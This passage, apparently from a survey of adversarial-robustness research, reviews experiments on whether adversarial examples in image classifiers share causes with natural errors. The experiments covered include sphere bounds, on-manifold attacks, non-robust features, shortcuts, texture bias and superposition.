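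The results depended heavily on the number of dimensions. The attack found no errors with fewer than 100 dimensions, and the average distance was about 0.7 with exactly 100.

Gilmer and colleagues prove a theorem that links the distance to the error rate. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a model gets wrong, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. If $\mu$ is at most one half, then for any model $d(E)$ is at most of the order of

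$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

and the researchers use this expression as their estimate of the limit itself. The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality like the one for Gaussian noise, with a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, in place of the half-space. Each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, so a cap that covers a share $\mu$ of the sphere begins only $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt n$ from the equator. In high dimensions, nearly every point is close to the equator.

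In 500 dimensions, the distance limit is about 0.10 for a model that misclassifies one in 100 points and 0.23 for a model that misclassifies one in ten million. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore little more than doubles the limit.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs to see how close real networks come to the limit. The training data ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit. This held equally for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters and for much simpler ones. The network with no observed errors probably falls a little short of the limit. It made no errors on 10 million inner-sphere points, which suggests an error rate below three in ten million. A rate that low would allow an average distance of at least 0.22, but the network's was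 0.18.

One of the three designs is simple enough to show what these rare errors are. Its learned boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1,$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network is right on every point of both spheres exactly when each $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, about 0.59, and 1. With unlimited data, training reached such a solution. With one million training points, 325 of the 500 coefficients ended up outside the range, yet the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the wrong coefficients average out. An attacker can shift the length into the coordinates whose coefficients are above 1, and the network then places a point from the inner sphere on the outer one.

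When the researchers started the network at a perfect solution, with every coefficient in the right range, ordinary training lowered the average loss but pushed coefficients out of that range. Within 1,000 steps, the attack found errors again.

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that the theorem carries over to real data, so they tested it on MNIST. They constructed an error set by cutting the space of images with a plane, across a direction in which the digits vary a lot. The set contained 1% of the digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. A network with about that error rate could therefore have its errors five times farther away, so the error rate does not explain most of the network's weakness. A cut across a direction in which the digits hardly vary produced an error set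 that contained only 0.01% of the digits but was on average 0.084 away, as would be expected under the unconstrained-directions account. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Attacks that stay on the manifold

The attack on the spheres produced on-manifold adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that could have occurred naturally. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) extended the idea to images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele drew the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, then randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each letter, with rotations of up to a quarter turn. This produced 1.12 million images of 28 by 28 pixels (*Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, 2019).

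The program that draws the letters is differentiable, so an attacker can compute how the loss depends on the letter's position, shear, size and rotation. Call these numbers $z$ and the drawing program $\mathrm{dec}$. An ordinary attack adds a small $\delta$ to the pixels, while the on-manifold attack adds a small $\zeta$ to $z$ and redraws the letter:

$$\tilde x=\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta),\qquad \|\zeta\|\le\eta.$$

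Every result is a properly drawn letter in a slightly different pose. No such program exists for handwritten digits, clothing or faces, so the researchers trained generative networks as substitutes, usually one for each class. These were imperfect, and the generated images of clothing and faces differed visibly from the real ones.

Stutz and colleagues first checked in which direction ordinary attacks move an image. For each attacked letter, they searched for the closest image the drawing program could make, which was usually almost identical to the original letter. The attack had therefore moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold, because movement along the manifold would have made a different letter image the closest one.

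Their explanation is that a well-trained network has almost the same low loss on every realistic image near $x$. If $x(t)$ is a path along the manifold, then

$$0=\frac{d}{dt}L(x(t))=\nabla L\cdot x'(t),$$

so the gradient has no component along the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient leaves it. The argument is weaker where the network makes natural errors, since the loss does vary along the manifold there.

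They then compared networks with different test errors. The success rate of on-manifold attacks rose and fell with the test error, while that of ordinary attacks stayed roughly constant, except in networks adversarially trained on ordinary attacks. For fully connected networks, the success rate of ordinary attacks stayed near 100% whatever the test error. The pattern also held for two other attack methods, and more weakly for adversarial examples made on one network and tried on another. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples improved ordinary accuracy.

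Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, and that ordinary robustness is independent of it. The first conclusion is not very surprising, because every on-manifold adversarial example is also a possible test image, so the attack and the test set measure the same errors in two ways. The second is more informative about a common cause, because the networks became much better at the natural task while remaining just as easy to attack.

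Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, report that on-manifold attacks on real datasets succeeded more often than off-manifold ones, against both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. This seems to conflict with the letter experiments, but the true manifold of a real dataset is unknown, so they had to approximate it. If the approximation includes unrealistic images, some of the errors they counted as on-manifold are actually off-manifold. The strengths of the two attacks are also hard to compare, because changes to a generator's inputs and changes to pixels have no common scale. Still, the result shows that on-manifold errors on real images may be more common than the letter experiments suggest. Xiao and colleagues also prove, for synthetic data, that adversarial training concentrates on off-manifold directions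 and neglects on-manifold ones. This agrees with the distances that Fawzi and colleagues measured for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10.

### Curves that cross themselves

In both the sphere and the letter experiments, each class has a separate manifold. Kindermans and Staats object that real classes often touch. Some handwritten 7s, for example, are indistinguishable from 1s. In 2022 they built a task in which the true boundary runs through the manifold. Each image shows a curve, and the network must classify the curve as crossing itself or not.

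A list of 1,200 random numbers, the latent code, determines each curve. A program computes 100 points along the curve, joins them with straight lines to check whether the curve crosses itself, and draws a greyscale picture of 60 by 60 pixels. A small change to the latent code makes a small change to the picture. Changing the latent code gradually can turn a curve that crosses itself into one that does not, and the program gives the correct label at every step.

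To estimate how hard each curve is, Kindermans and Staats changed its code in the direction that seemed most likely to alter the true label, using a second network, trained on a different family of curves, as a guide. They tried nine sizes of change, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recorded the smallest that altered the label. The distance to the true boundary is at most this size.

A ResNet-34, a standard image network, classified 98.75% of test images correctly after training on 66 million images, with no image repeated. Training on less data gave lower accuracy, 89.35% with about 33,000 images and 97.95% with about two million.

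Of the remaining misclassified curves, 53% were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all curves. This implies an error rate of about 11% among curves that close to the boundary and 0.6% among the rest. Curves that barely cross or barely miss crossing may therefore be a systematic failure region, though the experiment did not test whether they form a connected set. People also find many of the misclassified crossings hard to spot.

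Kindermans and Staats then attacked the network through the latent code, recomputing the correct label after each change. At the most damaging of the nine sizes of change, accuracy was still 94.8%. Larger changes did less harm because they often turned a hard curve into an easy one. The errors this attack found were closer to the true boundary than typical curves are, but not as close as the natural errors.

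Attacking the pixels was far more effective. A perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. Always answering "no crossing" would have scored about 65%. The attack worked on almost any curve, however far the curve was from the true boundary.

The researchers next trained a network on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to each pixel. The typical length of this noise is 4.8, 32 times the length of the attack. Under the same pixel attack, the new network classified 92.84% of images correctly, so noise training had removed about 92% of the errors. The remaining errors were about as close to the true boundary as natural errors are.

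Noise training increased the overlap between adversarial and natural errors. Before it, the pixel attack caused errors on easy and hard curves alike, while natural errors occurred mostly near the true boundary. Afterward, both kinds of error occurred mostly on the same hard curves. The training had mainly removed adversarial errors unrelated to how hard a curve was.

Kindermans and Staats describe noise training as inflating the manifold until it includes the attacked images. A safer description is probably that the noise supplied training data in directions the clean images had left unconstrained. When they split the attacks on the noise-trained network into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, the off-manifold part still accounted for most of the power, even though the attacks were now concentrated on meaningful parts of the picture. The remaining errors therefore occur on hard curves but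 not necessarily on the original manifold. PGD also remained much more damaging than random noise of the same length.

Noise training gave weaker protection at higher resolution. With pictures of 120 by 120 pixels, ordinary accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the strongest latent attack reduced it only to 98.62%. These pictures have four times as many pixels, so a pixel attack must be twice as long to change each pixel by the same amount. After noise training, accuracy under a pixel attack of length 0.30 was 88.52%, compared with 92.84% under the equivalent attack of length 0.15 at the lower resolution. Accuracy on the larger pictures was 96.50% at length 0.15, which changes each pixel half as much.

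On photographs, too, whether higher resolution makes a network easier to fool depends on how one measures the change to the image. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on pictures of vegetable seeds. The mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool the network on 90% of pictures fell from $2.42\times10^{-4}$ at 64 by 64 pixels to $4.32\times10^{-5}$ at 400 by 400, so by this measure the higher-resolution network was easier to fool. But the total $\ell_2$ length of that change rose from about 1.7 to about 4.6, so by total length it was harder to fool.

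### Why noise training did less for photographs

Ford and colleagues tried noise training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 2019, and it improved adversarial robustness only moderately. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. The 66 million curve images are about 55 times as many as ImageNet contains, and the network never saw one twice. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network did much better on noisy training images than on noisy test images, so it had largely memorised the training images rather than learned to classify any image under noise. More recently, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reported that adversarial training benefits substantially from larger training sets, and especially from high-quality synthetic images.

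A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels also has about 40 times as many pixel values, and therefore dimensions, as a curve image. Kindermans and Staats point out that the volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so teaching the network the right answer throughout that volume can require even more data. They do not expect the method to scale indefinitely.

Label quality may also matter, because the program labels every curve correctly, while many ImageNet pictures have several defensible labels. Because the curves are synthetic, the researchers could also be confident that no accidental pattern in the images revealed the label, which nobody can guarantee for photographs.

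These explanations are plausible, but the curve experiments tested only the effect of resolution. Nobody reran the noise training with few images or with wrong labels, so how much each factor contributes is unknown. Kindermans and Staats predict that networks trained on a dataset like ImageNet, but with more and cleaner data, would still have adversarial examples, and that noise training would work somewhat better.

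### Separate classes and touching classes

Most points on the spheres have an on-manifold error nearby, while on-manifold errors in the curve experiments are uncommon and mostly excusable. This is partly because the classes touch in the curve task but not in the sphere task. No point on a sphere is ambiguous, so every on-manifold error there is a plain mistake. When classes touch, a slightly misplaced learned boundary causes errors on inputs close to the true boundary. The sphere data are also spread evenly over 499 of the 500 dimensions, the ideal case for the error-volume account, whereas a letter in a given typeface varies in only a few ways.

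In all the tasks, natural errors and on-manifold adversarial examples decrease together. This happened across the letter networks. Among the sphere networks, a lower error rate came with a greater distance to the nearest error. In the curve task, raising the resolution cut natural errors from 1.25% to 0.41% and errors under the strongest latent attack from 5.2% to 1.38%.

The same increase in resolution that reduced natural errors by two-thirds also made the curve network more vulnerable to off-manifold pixel attacks when it trained without noise. This is hard to explain if natural errors and ordinary adversarial examples have a single cause. The sphere experiment cannot support or contradict this, because its attack searched only on the spheres. Neither kind of error logically requires the other. The classifier in the 3,072-coordinate example made no natural errors and was still easy to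 fool, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a classifier with natural errors need not have adversarial examples.

The arrangement of the classes along the manifold can affect errors off it. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) study classes that overlap in the directions in which the data vary most and differ clearly only in directions in which the data vary little. Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but a large insect can have longer wings than a hummingbird, and then only the beak tells them apart.

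When classes overlap in the high-variance directions, a network has to use the low-variance directions to separate them, and gradient descent learns these slowly. The loss is steepest in the directions where the data vary most, which limits the size of each training step, and steps of that size make little progress in the flatter directions. Haldar and colleagues prove this for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network. In an illustration with a neural network, training and test accuracy had reached 100% after 100 passes through the data, but the decision boundary was still too close to the data in the low-variance direction, and it kept improving with much longer training. When the classes did not overlap in the high-variance direction, the boundary settled quickly.

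This fills a gap in the theorem by Melamed and colleagues, which covers only directions in which the data do not vary at all. It also suggests one way the two kinds of error could be related. When inputs are hard to tell apart by their main features, the network has to rely on minor ones, and an attacker can exploit the decision boundary in those minor directions if training has not finished fitting it. In Haldar and colleagues' experiments, longer training and optimisation methods that correct for the uneven steepness of the loss both made networks much more robust without any adversarial examples in training. Batch normalisation, a common component that rescales activations during training, reduced the benefit.

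Known labels also allow researchers to check whether an attack has changed the correct answer. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) does this for linear models by counting only "consistent" attacks, which leave the true label unchanged. These attacks increased errors less than unrestricted ones did, so part of the apparent weakness came from perturbations that had changed the true class. But the overall pattern was the same, and consistent attacks could cause errors on more inputs as the models became more overparameterized (had more adjustable parameters relative to the data).

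## Experiments on predictive features that people cannot see

In the 3,072-coordinate example, the attacker succeeded by changing coordinates that carried no information about the class. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that attacks on image networks also exploit patterns that do predict the class, although people cannot see them. If so, some adversarial examples come from what the network has correctly learned about its data, and the same patterns could mislead it on unaltered photographs.

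### Useful, robust and non-robust features

A feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, is any function $f$ that turns an input into a single number, such as a measure of how furry an image is. They consider two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and scale every feature to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[y\,f(x)\bigr]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0.$$

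It is robust if it stays useful after the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\Bigr]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label.

For example, suppose inputs have two coordinates, which average 1 and 0.1 in one class and −1 and −0.1 in the other. They vary independently around these averages, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Either coordinate alone can classify 84% of inputs correctly, and each has a usefulness of about 0.71. An attacker who can move an input by 0.2 reduces the usefulness of the large coordinate only to 0.57 but that of the small coordinate to −0.71, so the small coordinate is a non-robust feature. The most accurate classifier adds the large coordinate to ten times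 the small one. It classifies 92% of inputs correctly, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses only the large coordinate, but its boundary is 0.2 from the average input of each class instead of 1.

Ordinary training does not penalize a classifier for relying on predictive features that someone could easily reverse, because the loss depends only on how well the features predict. Ilyas and colleagues prove, for two Gaussian classes, that adversarial training makes the classifier less sensitive to such features, even though they are useful.

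The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than the idea behind it. The score that the 3,072-coordinate classifier computes can meet the definition, even though all of its information comes from the first coordinate, which is robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because one can construct such a feature for any dataset. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows these constructions, but they rely on an experiment to show that real datasets contain non-robust features with information of their own.

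### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they chose a target class $t$ and used PGD to find a perturbation, with an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.5, that made the network classify the picture as $t$. They labelled the perturbed picture $t$. To a person, the new training set contains bird pictures labelled "cat" and deer pictures labelled "dog". Finally, they trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

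They chose the targets in two ways. In one version, they picked targets at random, which made the visible content of a picture useless for predicting its label. In the other, they gave every class the label of the next class in the list, which made the visible content misleading. A network that learned from that content would call an ordinary cat a deer. The researchers ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet photographs in nine groups of animals.

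| Training pictures | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) conclude that the perturbations contain patterns that also distinguish the classes in natural pictures. They argue that if the perturbations had only exploited the first network's oversensitivity to a pattern unrelated to cats, the new network could still have learned that pattern from the training pictures labelled "cat". But the pattern would not have helped with unaltered pictures of cats, so the new network would have done no better on them than by guessing.

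The fixed-shift result is stronger evidence than the random-target result, even though the accuracy is lower. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) pointed out that a perturbation towards "cat" may also slightly strengthen robust, visible features of cats. With random targets, nothing else in the picture counteracts this faint signal, so a network can learn from it. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten features, all provably robust. After training on the random-target set, it scored 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so robust features explain at least part of the 63.3% accuracy. After training on the fixed-shift set, it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, as expected if the robust features pointed to the wrong class.

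Another objection, from Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), is that the new network may simply be copying the old one, whose answers supply the labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network cannot be recovering the old one's weights. It may be copying the old network's features, but that would make it accurate only if those features were useful on natural pictures.

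The experiment may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-shift pictures. The original network's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that scored higher on clean pictures. One would expect this if separately trained networks learn many of the same non-robust features.

### Removing the non-robust features

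In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. They started with a randomly chosen picture and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same representation as another training picture. They then gave the adjusted picture the other picture's label. The resulting pictures should mainly contain features a robust network relies on.

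Ordinary training on these pictures produced a CIFAR-10 network with 21.85% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, compared with zero after ordinary training on the original pictures. Changing the data alone made the network more robust, which is good evidence that features in the data cause some of the weakness. But accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.25% to 85.40%, so the error rate on them roughly tripled.

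This experiment comes close to the strong test of a common cause, and it made only one of the two kinds of error rarer. The result isn't decisive, because the procedure probably also damaged some useful robust information, and average accuracy is weak evidence about any particular failure region. But it illustrates that non-robust features usually help on ordinary pictures, and can cause natural errors only where the usual connection between the pattern and the class breaks down.

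### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran showed that other adversarial examples contain almost nothing useful about the target class. To make them, he trained ten more networks on the same task, each from a different random start, and built an attack that had to fool one network $f$ without fooling the ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$. For a picture of true class $y$ and a target $t$, each step is

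$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\Bigl(x^{k}-\alpha\bigl[\nabla_xL(f,x^{k},t)+\tfrac1{10}\textstyle\sum_i\nabla_xL(f_i,x^{k},y)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The first gradient moves the picture towards the target class according to $f$, while the others keep it in the true class according to the ten networks. If all of the networks associate a pattern with the target class, adding that pattern lowers the first loss but raises the others, so the attack tends not to add it.

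At the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, ordinary PGD fooled the chosen network 99.6% of the time and Nakkiran's attack 98.6%. On a freshly trained network that was not one of the ten, the ordinary examples produced the target label 52.1% of the time, but Nakkiran's did so 0.8% of the time. Nakkiran's attack had therefore avoided patterns that networks of this kind generally learn.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-shift experiment. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached 23.7% accuracy on clean pictures, and one trained on the non-transferable examples reached 2.5%. The second network gave 75.9% of clean test pictures the label one place further along the list, the same shift used to mislabel the training pictures. It had therefore learned from the visible content, and essentially nothing about the target class from the perturbations.

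Nakkiran also made an artificial dataset in which adversarial examples do not come from fragile patterns in the data. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. Nakkiran then trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. This network changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of only 0.01, but stopping the training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Nakkiran attributes the vulnerability to the wrong labels, because fitting them forces the network's output to change very steeply between nearly identical images.

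Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful features. The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest, but neither settles how many of the adversarial examples that ordinary attacks find come from useful features.

### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measure this with a score. They use the term "adversarial bug" for an adversarial example that does not depend on adding or removing predictive features of the data. For each network they attack, they train four more with the same design and data but different random starts, and average the four networks' output probabilities. Let $\tilde f(x)$ be this average for a picture $x$. The score for an original picture $x$ and its attacked version $x'$ is

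$$\mathrm{JS}_\Delta=\frac{\mathrm{JS}\bigl(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x')\bigr)}{c},$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $c$ is its average value for pairs of clean pictures from the original and target classes. A score near 0 means that the other networks barely react to the perturbation, which suggests a bug. A score of 1 means that they respond to the two versions as differently as they would to real pictures of the two classes.

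To check that the score measures what they intend, Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to attacked pictures. The networks had seen the same kinds of change in training, so features learned from the data should mostly survive them. After the changes, the networks still gave ordinary PGD examples their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept their target label only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the correct label. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the fixed-shift experiment with both kinds. Ordinary examples gave 33.4% accuracy on clean pictures, and Nakkiran's non-transferable ones gave 7.8%.

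The mix depends on how large a perturbation the attacker may use. The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, for networks trained in three ways.

| $\ell_\infty$ limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
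| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, nearly all of the successful attacks on the ordinary network used patterns that the other networks also respond to. This means that an ordinary gradient attack tends to move towards features of the data when the limit is large enough to use them. With smaller limits it more often finds bugs, which seem to need smaller changes. Bugs are still common at 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack found a non-transferable example for almost every picture.

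Sharpness-aware training, in the middle column, makes a network keep a low loss even when someone slightly changes its weights:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|v\|<r}L(w+v,x,y)\Bigr].$$

Adversarial training has the same form as sharpness-aware training, but perturbs the input instead of the weights. Earlier researchers had guessed that sharpness-aware training also teaches networks more robust features. The 2026 results suggest that it mainly removes bugs. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the ordinary network misclassified 33.5% of attacked pictures and the sharpness-aware network 20.9%. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table shows that low-scoring errors fell from roughly 22 per 100 pictures in the ordinary network to 6 in the sharpness-aware one, while higher-scoring errors rose from roughly 12 to 15. Crawford and colleagues also measured the smallest perturbation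 that changes the features in a picture. Its average $\ell_2$ length was 0.38 for both the ordinary and sharpness-aware networks and 1.61 for an adversarially trained one.

They also found that bugs lie in narrow dips in the loss, so small random changes to the picture often undo them. Adversarial examples that use data features lie in broader dips, like those around natural pictures.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on removing non-robust features. Ordinary training on the filtered pictures gave only 2.0% robust accuracy at the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Bugs are unlikely to explain the gap, because only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. The network had apparently still learned non-robust features from pictures that were supposed to lack them. The researchers suggest that robust features are partly made up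 of non-robust ones, and that filtering the pictures therefore cannot fully separate them.

The score uses agreement among networks as a sign of real patterns in the data, but all five networks share a design and a training set. If that design or a set of wrong labels caused the same flaw in each of them, the flaw would look like a data feature. The fixed-shift experiment makes this less of a concern for the ordinary examples as a group, because a new network would not learn to classify clean pictures from a shared flaw. Any single example could still reflect such a flaw. Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds probably form a continuous range.

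### Shortcuts

Some natural errors also come from patterns that usually predict the class. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different data. In the paper's simplest example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the positions.

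Similar failures occur with real photographs and X-rays. Networks that recognise cows on grass can miss them on a beach. A network for detecting pneumonia did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the X-rays, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals. Cows on beaches and X-rays from new hospitals are good candidates for systematic failure regions.

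Geirhos and colleagues count nearly invisible high-frequency patterns as shortcut features too, and they treat adversarial weakness and failures in unfamiliar settings as symptoms of the same problem. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024) likewise argue in *Be Persistent* that shortcut learning is a shared cause of adversarial vulnerability, poor generalisation and bias towards majority groups. They propose a research programme to find one method for detecting shortcut learning, but do not test their argument experimentally.

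The general idea is reasonable, because ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label. But a shortcut and a non-robust feature fail under different conditions. Grass is a shortcut for cows, yet it is probably a fairly robust feature, because slight changes to each pixel cannot turn a meadow into a beach. A faint pattern that appeared in every photograph of a cat, in any setting, would be non-robust but would never mislead the network on a natural picture. A feature can directly cause both kinds of error only if a small perturbation can reverse it and it points to the wrong class in some natural pictures.

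### Texture and the ImageNet-A photographs

Texture is a plausible candidate for such a feature. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture that keeps a cat's shape but replaces its fur with elephant skin. Standard networks label it an elephant. This shows that texture can determine a network's label, but not how many mistakes on ordinary photographs texture causes.

Most of the work on that question uses ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 difficult photographs introduced by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. Although the title calls them adversarial, the photographs are unaltered, so the mistakes on them are natural errors. The researchers downloaded many pictures of objects in 200 ImageNet classes from the internet and tested two ResNet-50 networks on them. They discarded a picture if either network labelled it correctly in any of ten crops or gave its true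 class a probability above 15%. They also limited how often any one confusion could occur, and then chose clear pictures by hand. This reduced 81,413 dragonfly pictures to 80.

Any set of pictures chosen in this way would have an error rate near 100% on the networks used to choose it. The failures of other networks are more informative. A DenseNet-121 not used in the selection classified about 2% of the pictures correctly, although ordinary classifiers usually got at least 90% right on standard pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that people get about 90% of the ImageNet-A pictures right. The networks tested dated from 2019 to 2021, and the researchers found that better designs helped more than extra training data did.

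After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that networks rely too much on colour, texture and background, such as using snow to identify shovels. They also found that networks apply concepts too broadly, for example by labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. Other failures were less regular, as when the label switched between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel across successive pictures of one swimming alligator.

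Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, tried to measure the role of texture in these errors. They gave a ResNet-50 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 kinds of texture and recorded which objects it took them for. This produced, for each texture $i$, a list $A_i$ of how strongly the network associates it with each of 1,000 object classes. They then assigned each photograph the texture whose list was most similar to the network's output probabilities $p(x)$ for that photograph:

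$$\text{texture}(x)=\arg\max_i\frac{p(x)\cdot A_i}{\|p(x)\|\,\|A_i\|}.$$

Hoak and colleagues also used ordinary ImageNet photographs to find the most common texture for each object class. In more than 90% of the ImageNet-A pictures, the assigned texture differed from the usual texture of the true class. In up to 60%, it also matched the usual texture of the class the network had wrongly chosen. They conclude that texture bias explains these errors.

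The evidence doesn't establish that, because the method infers the texture from the network's answer and then uses the texture to explain the answer. If a network calls a photograph a honeycomb for any reason, its output will tend to resemble its output for honeycomb-like textures, so the method will tend to assign one of those textures. ImageNet-A contains only pictures for which a ResNet-50 gave the true class a low probability, so a mismatch with the true class's texture is likely from the start. The 90% figure is also less striking because there are 56 textures to choose from. If the classes' usual textures were spread evenly among them, a randomly assigned texture would differ from the true class's usual texture about 98% of the time.

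Hoak and colleagues did check the assigned textures against human judgement, using ordinary ImageNet photographs. Ten graduate students each labelled 200 photographs, choosing from four textures for each one. Their choices matched the method's 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The method therefore captures something people can see, but agreement ranged from over 90% for hairy and fluffy textures to 13% for cobwebbed ones. Several networks with other designs gave similar results, though the same circularity affects them all.

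The texture result is therefore a correlation, and a partly circular one. It would be more convincing if people had named the textures in ImageNet-A without knowing the network's answers. To test whether texture causes the errors, researchers would have to replace the texture in a misclassified photograph, leave the shape and background alone, and see whether the network then classified it correctly. Hoak and colleagues altered no photographs, and they leave for future work the question of whether texture also explains ordinary adversarial examples.

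### Which adversarial examples could share a cause with natural errors

Adversarial examples that use features of the data are the most likely to share a cause with systematic natural errors. Separately trained networks fail on many of the same ImageNet-A photographs, probably because of something they have in common, such as their training data or design. Transferable adversarial examples also affect separately trained networks, and the fixed-shift experiment shows that at least some of them come from patterns in the data.

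Adversarial bugs are poor candidates for a shared cause. They depend on one network's random initial weights, mostly disappear when the image is flipped or cropped, and have little effect on other networks. The leftover initial weights in the theorem by Melamed and colleagues should produce errors of this kind, because every network starts with different weights. A single network might still have its own natural failure region, but bugs cannot explain failures that many networks share.

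Even for transferable examples, the link to natural failures is still only a possibility. The relabelling experiments show that attackers exploit patterns which help on natural pictures, and the shortcut experiments show that other useful patterns mislead networks on natural pictures, but neither shows that the same pattern does both. A fairly direct test would be to train a network only on the fixed-shift pictures, so that it has to rely heavily on non-robust features. If those features also cause natural errors, an ordinary network should be wrong more often on the clean pictures that this network gets wrong, and should more often give the same wrong answers. The comparison would have to account for pictures that are hard for any network, and for causes inside the network, such as superposition, that could produce both kinds of error without a misleading pattern in the data.

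## Experiments on features that share directions inside a network

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of fur, that the network represents as a direction in its activation space. A 20-dimensional layer has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. The readout of one feature then also responds to features with overlapping directions, which researchers call interference. Interference could cause errors on both attacked and unaltered inputs, even if every feature the network has learned reliably predicts the label.

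### Why overlap can be worthwhile

Much of the research uses a toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Its input $x$ is simply a list of feature values, so the researchers know every feature in advance. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into a shorter hidden vector $h$, and the model then tries to reconstruct the original values:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

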